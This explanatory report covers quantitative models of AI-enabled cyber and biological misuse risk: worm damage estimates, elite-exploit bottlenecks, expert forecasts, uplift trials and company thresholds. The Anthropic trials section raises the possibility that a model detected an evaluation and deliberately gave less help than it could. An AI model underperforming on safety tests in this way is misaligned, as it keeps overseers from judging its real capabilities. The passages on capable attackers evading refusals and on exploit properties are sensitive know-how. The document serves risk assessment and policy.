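To test which method is more accurate, researchers could randomly assign experts to answer either the narrow questions or the broad one about something that will be known within a year, such as total ransomware payments, and compare both sets of answers with the outcome. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about their own forecasts. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly figures show no change, the modellers know they have to revise it. SaferAI's researchers want to collect both kinds of estimate in future and use the direct ones to find weaknesses in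 their models. Halstead and Righetti have already used both in their study of computer worms.

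## Estimating the damage from AI-enabled computer worms

SaferAI's models start from general benchmarks and cover nine attack scenarios. Halstead and Righetti, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, instead started with one type of attack. They identified its main bottleneck and asked how much harm would follow if a test showed that AI removes it.

A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to the next without the attacker having to break into each one. The estimate covers only the economic losses from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of computers.

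### Elite exploits as the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is writing what they call an elite exploit, which has four properties:

- The victim doesn't have to click on, open or visit anything.
- The attacker can run any code on the victim's computer from a distance.
- The code has at least administrator rights, so it can also destroy backups.
- The exploit works on more than 10 million systems.

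The 2017 leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency (NSA) provided a natural experiment. A group called the Shadow Brokers published several stolen tools on 14 April, including EternalBlue, an elite exploit for Windows. North Korea released WannaCry on 12 May and Russia released NotPetya on 27 June, both using the leaked exploits. They are the only data-damaging worms since 2009 to cause at least $1 billion in damage. Both appeared within eleven weeks of the leak, which suggests that a lack of elite exploits had been limiting attackers.

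The experiment wasn't clean. Russian hackers had started work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the NSA exploits by February, before the public leak. Russia and North Korea may also have had elite exploits of their own but saved them for espionage, since using one in a worm reveals it. Halstead and Righetti think Russia probably had them and North Korea probably didn't. Whether a country lacked such exploits or was saving them, they are scarce even for states.

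Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one and usually sell to governments. If many tier-2 hackers could write these exploits, the supply would be large and the price would collapse.

However, an exploit alone isn't enough. Anyone could download the leaked tools, yet no hobbyist or lone professional used them to launch a comparable worm before most users had patched. Even North Korea's worm, WannaCry, contained serious errors. The rough labour estimates also overlap, at 12 to 60 person-months for EternalBlue and 3 to 25 for WannaCry. The claim that the exploit is by far the harder part therefore rests more on prices and the record of attacks than on labour.

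Some worms might not need an elite exploit. Attackers could combine several weaker exploits, infect visitors to a popular website, or use AI to let the worm adapt after release. Scientific American reports that researchers have built a prototype of an AI-powered worm in an isolated virtual environment. Such worms aren't limited to a single weakness, so a test for elite exploits might give no warning of them.

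### A test result designed for a risk model

Halstead and Righetti call their hypothetical test result "Elite Exploit Uplift". In it, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to frontier AI lets 25% of tier-2 attackers find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. By default, they assume the AI model is open-weight and has no safeguards. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had already set out to convert capability tests into risk assessments for biology.

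This result is easier to use than a benchmark percentage because it specifies the attacker, the time available and the finished product. In the hypothetical study, participants have to find the flaw, choose their tools and cope with the AI's mistakes, so the 25% already reflects difficulties that an analyst would otherwise have to correct for. The analyst can enter that figure directly into the model as tier 2's ability to write elite exploits. Murray and colleagues had to ask experts to guess the equivalent figures from benchmark tasks.

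Such a study would be expensive. With 40 participants, it would take ten person-years of skilled work, and if ten of them succeeded, the exact 95% interval for the success rate would still run from 13% to 41%. The survey behind the report also covered only one possible result. If a real study found 2%, there would be 200 to 2,000 tier-2 hackers with elite exploits, but the survey didn't estimate the damage they would do.

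### Capability and willingness

For each attacker tier, the model multiplies two probabilities:

**chance of an attack from a tier = chance that the tier is capable × chance that at least one attacker in it is willing**

It then combines the five tiers and multiplies by the damage:

**expected damage = [1 − product over tiers of (1 − chance of an attack from that tier)] × damage per attack**

The model counts only the first major worm of the year, because that worm might prompt better defences or inspire copycats. It also leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

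The two parts of capability are writing the exploit and building the rest of the worm. The table shows Halstead and Righetti's median estimates for one year without further AI progress. The last two columns come from their survey of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments.

| Tier | Number of actors | Can write elite exploits | Can build the rest | At least one willing: Halstead and Righetti | At least one willing: experts | At least one willing: superforecasters |
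|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| 3 | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| 5 | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Multiplying Halstead and Righetti's medians gives a 4.2% chance of a worm attack per year, nearly all of it from states. Hobbyists and lone professionals add little to the risk because they can't write the exploits, even if they are willing to release a worm. The leading states have the ability but rarely have a reason to use it this way.

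If AI raises tier-2 hackers' chance of writing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and nothing else changes, the annual chance of an attack rises only to 5.8%, because they would still have just an 8% chance of building the rest of the worm. If that 8% also rose to 50% (an invented figure), the annual chance of an attack would be 14%. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that can write elite exploits would probably help with the other tasks too, and the size of the uplift depends heavily on whether they are right.

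The model assumes that either every attacker in a tier is capable or none is, which probably makes the estimate too low. Suppose ten tier-2 hackers (an invented number) want to release a worm, and each has a 2% chance (25% × 8%) of being able to. The chance of an attack is 2% if they all succeed or fail together, but 18% if their chances are independent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

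Estimates of willingness differ most for tier 3, which includes criminal gangs and some terrorist groups. The superforecasters' median was 90%, but Halstead and Righetti give 4% because no gang is known to have released a worm that it expected to cause destruction across a whole country. The Ukrainian gang behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention.

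The median expert put the chance that at least one tier-5 state would be willing to release such a worm at 35%, compared with 5% for the median superforecaster. But North Korea has made far more money from targeted thefts than from WannaCry, and NotPetya damaged Russian companies, so both countries have reasons not to release another worm.

Each group's own medians for capability and willingness imply an annual chance of an attack, without further AI progress, of 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. If the annual chance were 38%, the chance of no such worm appearing in the eight years from 2018 to 2025 would be only 2%, yet none appeared. Only four experts answered these questions, and multiplying medians may not reproduce any one person's view. But most of the experts' 38% is the chance of an attack by a state, and the absence of such a worm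 in those years suggests that this part is too high.

### What a worm could cost

The damage range starts from the two worms of 2017. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up the losses of eight companies that the worm hit directly ($1.8 billion) and the lost profits of those companies' customers ($7.3 billion). The total may be too high because competitors picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it excludes Ukrainian companies and about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion, which they calculate is $17,000 per infected computer.

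WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers. At $17,000 each, the damage would be about $4 billion. This serves as an upper limit because WannaCry did less harm to each computer than the $17,000 figure implies. Scaling up WannaCry's cost to English hospitals gives about $1 billion.

Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher found and activated after seven hours. NotPetya entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software and then spread only within their networks. Halstead and Righetti estimate the cost of a worst-case version in four ways:

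| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders' reactions |
| The world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine did to NotPetya (0.5%) | $408 billion | Relies on the minister's unverified claim |
| 5% of the world's 2 billion computers need replacing, at $500 each | $50 billion | Leaves out lost business |
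| Three scenarios from Lloyd's, the London insurance market | $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion | The worm spreads by phishing, not by an elite exploit |

For the third method, the report gives $25 billion, but 100 million computers at $500 each cost $50 billion.

In the Lloyd's scenarios, published in 2019, an employee opens an infected email. The worm then spreads through the company's network and emails itself to the victim's contacts. It reaches 250,000 to 613,000 companies and encrypts roughly 30 million to 73 million computers. The cost is about $2,600 to $2,800 per computer, far below the NotPetya figure. In most industries, the worm infects only 10% to 20% of an affected company's computers. NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, so a worm with an elite exploit could spread further than Lloyd's assumed.

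Halstead and Righetti doubt the highest totals. A worm slows down as it runs out of new victims, which gives defenders time to disconnect their systems. Damage also doesn't grow in proportion to infections, because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers. They conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 could have cost around $100 billion. Security has improved since then, so for today they use about $150 billion, from the Lloyd's scenarios, as a rough upper bound and $10 billion as a lower bound.

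The report doesn't apply this range consistently. Its simulation of the survey answers uses $1 billion to $150 billion, and another calculation uses $10 billion to $100 billion. Lowering the bottom of the range from $10 billion to $1 billion reduces its logarithmic midpoint from $39 billion to $12 billion. The final result is an uplift of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty.

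### What respondents said when asked directly

The survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, also included direct questions about the overall risk, so that the result would not depend entirely on the model's structure. It ran in two waves between July 2025 and January 2026. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first wave, which contained the direct questions, and four experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the second.

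Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the report's own estimates. Unlike participants in a Delphi study, they had no chance to discuss their answers and revise them.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
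| The same, given Elite Exploit Uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, given Elite Exploit Uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The experts' estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm is 3.5 times as high in the second scenario as in the baseline, and the superforecasters' estimate is three times as high. The events of 2026 can't show which group was right, because both scenarios are hypothetical. The baseline assumes that AI stopped improving, and the second scenario assumes a study that did not take place.

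Halstead and Righetti consider the respondents' baselines for expected damage implausibly high, so they give more weight to their other methods. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, which is on the order of $1 billion a year over the 17 years from 2009 to 2025. The baselines are at least ten times that. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain the gap, because worm damage has a heavy tail and the largest attacks should account for most of it.

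Part of the gap probably comes from small chances of very large losses. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026. Such losses are far above the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti consider plausible for one worm, but that 0.1% chance alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage.

The historical average is also an uncertain guide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 2% chance of a worm causing $200 billion in damage. Such worms would add $4 billion a year to expected damage, but there would be a 71% chance of seeing none in 17 years.

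This dispute affects the relative increase less than it affects the dollar amounts. Expected damage rises about 4.5-fold for the experts and 3.3-fold for the superforecasters. Those increases would add roughly $2 billion to $3.5 billion a year to a baseline of $1 billion, which is within the model's range. With the respondents' own baselines, they add $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters.

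### Disagreement over release policy

Besides the four-month head start for vetted defenders, respondents also assessed a policy of keeping models closed, training them to refuse requests for exploits and protecting them against jailbreaks. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected this policy, too, to reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with open-weight release without safeguards. But answers on both policies varied widely, and some respondents expected little effect.

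Respondents thought that refusals would mainly stop attackers in tiers 1 and 2. More capable attackers could get around the refusals, or steal the model and sell its exploits to others. Refusals also prevent defenders from using the model to find flaws. Some respondents argued that the eventual open release would cancel out the benefits of the head start.

The question about closed models also included the assumption that open-weight models would be no better than the best ones available in August 2024. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 are now far more capable, so attackers can switch to them if a closed model refuses to help. The survey therefore probably overstates how much safeguards on closed models would reduce the risk today.

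### Forecast dates and the models of 2026

In the first wave, respondents also forecast when AI would reach Elite Exploit Uplift. The report's summary gives a median of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while a later passage gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti say the forecast dates now look too late.

Claude Mythos Preview came close to producing an elite exploit in early 2026. Its exploit for FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, gained full control remotely and without any action by the victim. But FreeBSD runs on too few systems to meet the 10-million requirement. The model's Windows exploits also fell short, because they need prior access to the computer.

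Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview and without safeguards would meet their condition. GLM-5.3 may be such a model, but its Firefox exploits were not elite, because the victim had to open a web page and the exploit only took a file. The Firefox project also cost more than ten times a tier-2 attacker's $10,000 budget.

These results make 2029 or 2031 look like a late estimate for when the technical ability to write elite exploits arrives. But specialists with large budgets produced these results, and none of the tests measured how many tier-2 hackers could do the same in three months.

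## Estimating the risk of biological misuse

The formula for cyber risk also works for biology, with harm usually counted in deaths instead of dollars, but analysts have almost no data to put into it. Anterola and colleagues note that analysts can correct a cyber estimate against breach reports and tests on simulated networks, but nobody has observed a sophisticated modern biological attack succeed from start to finish. Biology also has no equivalent of an internet scan that counts vulnerable systems, because the number of victims depends on whether an outbreak spreads.

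The lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, as Murray and colleagues point out, but the limit is loose. Righetti cites nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. Fifty years without such an epidemic give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 7% for the chance of one in a given year.

Rare events also account for most of the harm. Righetti collected estimates of the average number of deaths in an epidemic, most of which lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

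Most biological tests of AI models consist of questions and answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, the best models scored about 52% by mid-2026, compared with 22% for expert virologists. But an attacker would also need physical resources and tacit skill, which people acquire through practice. According to Epoch AI, existing tests arguably miss these physical bottlenecks, and measuring them probably requires studies of people doing physical work.

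### Why one hard step limits the total

Suppose an attack has three steps. An attacker has a 50% chance of finding and understanding the necessary information, then a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work, then a 20% chance of carrying out the attack. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The overall chance is 0.50 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.1%. If AI makes the first step certain to succeed, the overall chance doubles to 0.2%, and better information can't raise it further. If AI also raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 10%, the overall chance is 2%, or 20 times the original.

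Even the doubling may be too high, because it assumes that people who need AI for the first step do as well in the laboratory as people who don't. If those who need AI have a 0.2% chance of completing the laboratory work, the overall chance rises from 0.1% to just 0.12%.

The estimated risk is higher if an attacker can complete the hard step in several ways. If there are three independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can try all of them has about a 3% chance of completing the step, which roughly triples the overall chance of success. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn that an estimate based on a single route is too low wherever attackers can switch to another. They also expect the hard steps to become easier, because AI design tools and laboratory automation may turn some physical problems into information problems. Analysts whose low estimates depend on a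 hard step therefore need to keep checking how difficult it is.

### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti's model estimates the chance that an individual or a very small group will cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six factors:

**expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success rate × operational success rate × share who try in a given year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

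The AI scenario assumes that, in a randomised trial, AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It also assumes that AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

| Factor | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
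| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success rate, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success rate, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success rate | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who try each year, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Number per million who try each year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Righetti's tables label the operational row as the share of attackers who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but the totals make sense only if the row gives the share who succeed.

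In the baseline, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 PhDs who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the annual chance of an attempt from this group is 0.6%. The other two groups bring the total to 0.8%. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic and assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does. The published results come from a simulation, so they differ from the results of multiplying these numbers directly.

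| Result | Baseline, multiplied | Baseline, Righetti | With AI, multiplied | With AI, Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out an attack | 124,000 | 89,000 | 1.13 million | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.16% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 4,100 | 2,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 |

In the AI scenario, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, and in the remaining year an epidemic would kill millions of people. Righetti values the additional 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion. In a more severe scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, and the expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

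The published death figures are medians of the simulated results, but expected harm should be a mean. In the baseline, 90% of the results lie between 146 and 35,000 deaths a year. If the results are lognormally distributed, as many of Righetti's inputs are, the mean is about four times the median. The additional deaths in the AI scenario would then be closer to 50,000 a year than 12,000.

About a third of the increase in risk follows directly from the hypothetical laboratory result. Raising the graduates' laboratory success rate alone, from 1% to 11%, increases the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the PhDs' success rate and multiply everyone else's by ten, which raises the annual chance to 0.69%. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try once the task became easier. The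 attack-planning result doesn't change the operational success rate, because Righetti assumes that AI's help roughly offsets the lower ability of the additional people who reach that stage.

The share of people who would try is the weakest input. Righetti compares several kinds of evidence for it. Past cases of people who pursued biological agents suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. American attempts to assassinate a president, which Righetti considers about as common as attempts at epidemic terrorism worldwide, suggest about 0.1 per million people. Forecasters' answers for PhDs ranged from 1 to 100 per million, which Righetti treats as an upper bound. Righetti settles on 0.3 per million for PhDs, with a range of 0.03 to 3. At the top of that range, the baseline chance of an epidemic would be 1.2% a year, which is higher than the central estimate for the AI scenario.

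Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year in the baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario, close to Righetti's figures. But they had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have influenced their estimates. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same input didn't overlap.

### A forecast based on a virology test

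The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, used a larger panel that had not seen Righetti's estimates. The panel's 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates to account for hypothetical test results and safeguards.

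| Assumption | Median expert's annual chance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since the study counts only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. These figures aren't directly comparable with Righetti's, which cover only lone attackers and include smaller epidemics.

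Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers would then put the risk at 1.5% a year. But when the institute surveyed another panel after o3's result, for a study of a laboratory trial, the median estimate for a similar outcome was still 0.3%. The panels and questions differed, so this doesn't prove that the first group was wrong, but it suggests that forecasters react more strongly to a hypothetical test result than to a real one. People who imagine an AI that matches top virologists may also imagine that it has many other abilities.

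In the safeguards scenario, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks, and the law requires suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought this would remove about 90% of the added risk. The institute also lists keeping the most capable models closed among these measures. As in the worm survey, today's open-weight models don't meet that condition, so the scenario's 0.4% can't be used as an estimate of current risk.

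### Planning trials and company decisions

Some AI companies run uplift trials, which compare a group that works with a model to a group that has only the internet. Anthropic uses the internet as the baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes one of Anthropic's trials. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group could use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed such a trial for only one of the seven companies it examined.

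Anthropic reported in May 2025 that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and it applied stronger safeguards to the model as a precaution. It has also run trials in which experts write laboratory protocols, and it treats a score ratio of 2 as the warning level. According to Anterola and colleagues, the ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic published no uncertainty intervals for either. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this could be noise, or that the newer model detected the test and gave less help than it could have.

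Small trials can't distinguish a ratio of 1.97 between two groups' average scores from a ratio of 2. In a hypothetical trial, two groups of ten people average 40% and 79%, and individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The measured ratio is 1.97, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 2.8.

A ratio of 2 also has no clear meaning for risk, because a plan's score is not its chance of working. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan has ten parts and fails if any one is wrong. If each part independently has a 40% chance of being right, the plan works about once in 10,000 attempts. At 80%, it works about once in nine, so doubling the score makes success about 1,000 times as likely. But if the plan still contains one fatal error that the model can't fix, the score can double without changing the chance of success.

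Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons risk. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report released with the model), a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. The policy no longer specifies which test results would show that a model has crossed either threshold. Instead, Anthropic weighs the trials alongside other evidence and must argue convincingly that the model doesn't significantly raise the risk.

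Anthropic has treated its leading models as meeting CB-1 since Opus 4. Its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview covers a protocol trial and a trial based on a catastrophic scenario. No participant's plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and Anthropic decided the model did not reach CB-2. In June, Anthropic reached the same decision on Mythos 5 but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

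Anthropic later decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, objects that the decision depends mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed its threshold for that level. This kind of precautionary rule lets a company apply safeguards without estimating the number of attackers or deaths.

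### Laboratory trials with novices

Two studies from February 2026 show how much the result depends on the task. In the first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and outperformed experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

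The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), reports a trial of practical laboratory work by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety filters. Earlier public studies of practical laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer, or lasted only a short time.

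Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but it doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. Because so few people finished in either group, a trial of this size would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate.

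The AI group did have a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

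Righetti's AI scenario requires an increase of 10 percentage points. In Active Site's trial, the 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of the scenario. The comparison is imperfect because most participants were still undergraduates and had eight weeks instead of three months.

The gap between the two studies fits the example with one hard step, but participants' lack of practice with AI may explain part of the gap. In the computer study, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with more practice might get more help from the same models.

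The models have also improved greatly since then. Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, notes in an article for METR (2026) that companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check what results on the faster benchmarks mean, but warns that this would not be enough for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw. The trial also tested only novices. Studies of whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be much harder to run, although Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is based on that ability.

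In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results, which also provided a rare check on expert judgement.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

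The virologists' predictions were the furthest from the results, perhaps because experts forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But the errors are a reason to be cautious about any biological risk model that relies on experts' estimates of novices' success rates.

When 65 of the respondents learned the results, their median estimate of the annual chance of a large human-caused outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate was 0.7%. Parry and colleagues describe this as a fivefold increase in laboratory success that doubles the risk. In Righetti's model, multiplying the laboratory success rates of graduates and others by five, with everything else unchanged, also doubles the annual chance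 of an epidemic. The risk grows more slowly than the success rates because most of the baseline risk comes from PhDs, whose abilities don't change in this calculation.

### Whether to estimate at all

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a biological threshold using the method behind their cyber threshold, but concluded that they had too little evidence. They wanted a test that models had not saturated, that several organisations had validated and that covered every step from planning to attack. No existing test met all three conditions. Question sets cover only the early steps, and outsiders can't replicate Anthropic's trials. The team also found no published expert survey that gave a probability for each step against a clear baseline. They therefore gave no figures for attempts or casualties.

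More tests would not solve the whole problem. Experts can make their estimates more consistent, but nobody can check the estimates against attacks that have not happened. Righetti acknowledges that analysts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

The case for estimating anyway is that companies and governments have to make decisions, and without numbers they often rely on vague language. Anthropic's thresholds depend on whether a model can "significantly help" an attacker. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company admitted that it is hard to be confident whether a model meets the lower threshold, and that many models already meet the upper one if it is read literally. Righetti's "10 percentage points more graduates" leaves much less room for dispute.

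Some conclusions also hold even if some inputs are very wrong. The chance that an attack causes an epidemic and the number of deaths per epidemic are the same in Righetti's baseline and AI scenario, so they cancel out in the ratio of the two risks. Risk would still increase sevenfold if an epidemic killed 250,000 people instead of 2.5 million. But the increase does depend on who is willing to attack. If ten times as many PhDs would try, it is less than threefold, because AI adds less to the abilities of people who already have the skills.

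A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. Suppose safeguards cost $200 million a year and prevent half of the additional harm in Righetti's AI scenario (both figures are invented). Even if the $100 billion estimate is 100 times too high, the safeguards prevent $500 million of expected harm a year and are worth the cost. If it is 1,000 times too high, they prevent only $50 million, which is less than they cost. An analyst who can't rule out an error that large has to defend the safeguards on other grounds, such as wanting to avoid even a small chance of millions of deaths.

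## How to check a finished estimate

A reader can find many of the errors in a risk estimate using only its published tables. Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Do the inputs use the same units and cover the same period?
2. Where does each input come from?
3. Which input changes the total most?
4. Does the total subtract the benefits to defenders?
5. Does the result carry the uncertainty of its inputs?
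6. Does the estimate agree with what has already happened?
7. Does it predict anything that could turn out to be false?

The cyber calculation that Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026 is a good test case because it lists every input. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to global cyber losses. They call the inputs illustrative and advise against using them for release decisions without independent validation.

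### Rebuilding the $67.9 billion

The calculation starts from the estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime losses and divides it among ten types of attack. For each type, it assumes that AI brings some extra attempts, which have their own success rate:

**added harm = baseline attempts × extra share × success rate of extra attempts × loss per success**

For phishing, this is 80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

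| Tier | Type of attack | Baseline attempts a year | Loss per success | Baseline success rate | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing, account takeover | 80 million | $10,000 | 10% | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| AT1 | Common malware | 20 million | $20,000 | 10% | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| AT2 | Business email fraud | 2 million | $250,000 | 17% | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
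| AT2 | Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | $550,000 | 20% | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware or network takeover, large firms | 50,000 | $4 million | 50% | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| AT3 | Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | $4 million | 50% | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
| AT4 | Zero-day attacks on hardened targets | 2,500 | $50 million | 20% | 5% | 1% | $63 million |
| AT4 | Attacks through suppliers | 700 | $500 million | 10% | 5% | 1% | $175 million |
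| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | $3 billion | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | $7 million |
| AT5 | National-scale compromise | 12 | $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | $2 million |

The ten results do add up to $67.9 billion, but the estimate assumes that AI helps only the extra attempts. The 80 million phishing attempts that would happen anyway keep their 10% success rate, although the people behind them could use the same model. If existing attackers in the three lower tiers also reached the higher success rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

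### Units, period and sources

All ten rows are in dollars per year, so they can be added. Anterola and colleagues compare the total with the $1 billion in California's SB 53, but only as a rough reference point, since that figure is for a single incident.

A second mismatch is that the $500 billion total includes $100 billion of defence spending. Because the ten rows have to add up to that total, the table counts this spending as losses from successful attacks. Without the defence spending, the added harm would be about $54 billion.

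The table has 50 inputs, five for each type of attack. Only two come from a test of an AI model, and both are the 60% success rate in AT3 that Mythos Preview achieved on the undefended 32-step range. The other 48 are assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline attempts, success rates and losses to reach $500 billion, so the match with that total isn't evidence that any of those inputs is correct.

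### Two success rates for one attack

The paper also calculates a success rate for the AT3 takeover by multiplying the success rates of its steps. The result is 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% in the table. Anterola and colleagues say the two figures estimate the same quantity. They leave the difference as an open question and don't use the 8.4% in the total.

Part of the gap arises because the 8.4% uses SaferAI's ransomware estimates for attackers without AI, with two of the steps left out, while the 60% describes an AI agent that starts inside a network with no defenders. The right comparison for the 8.4% is therefore the table's baseline rate for AT3, which is 50%.

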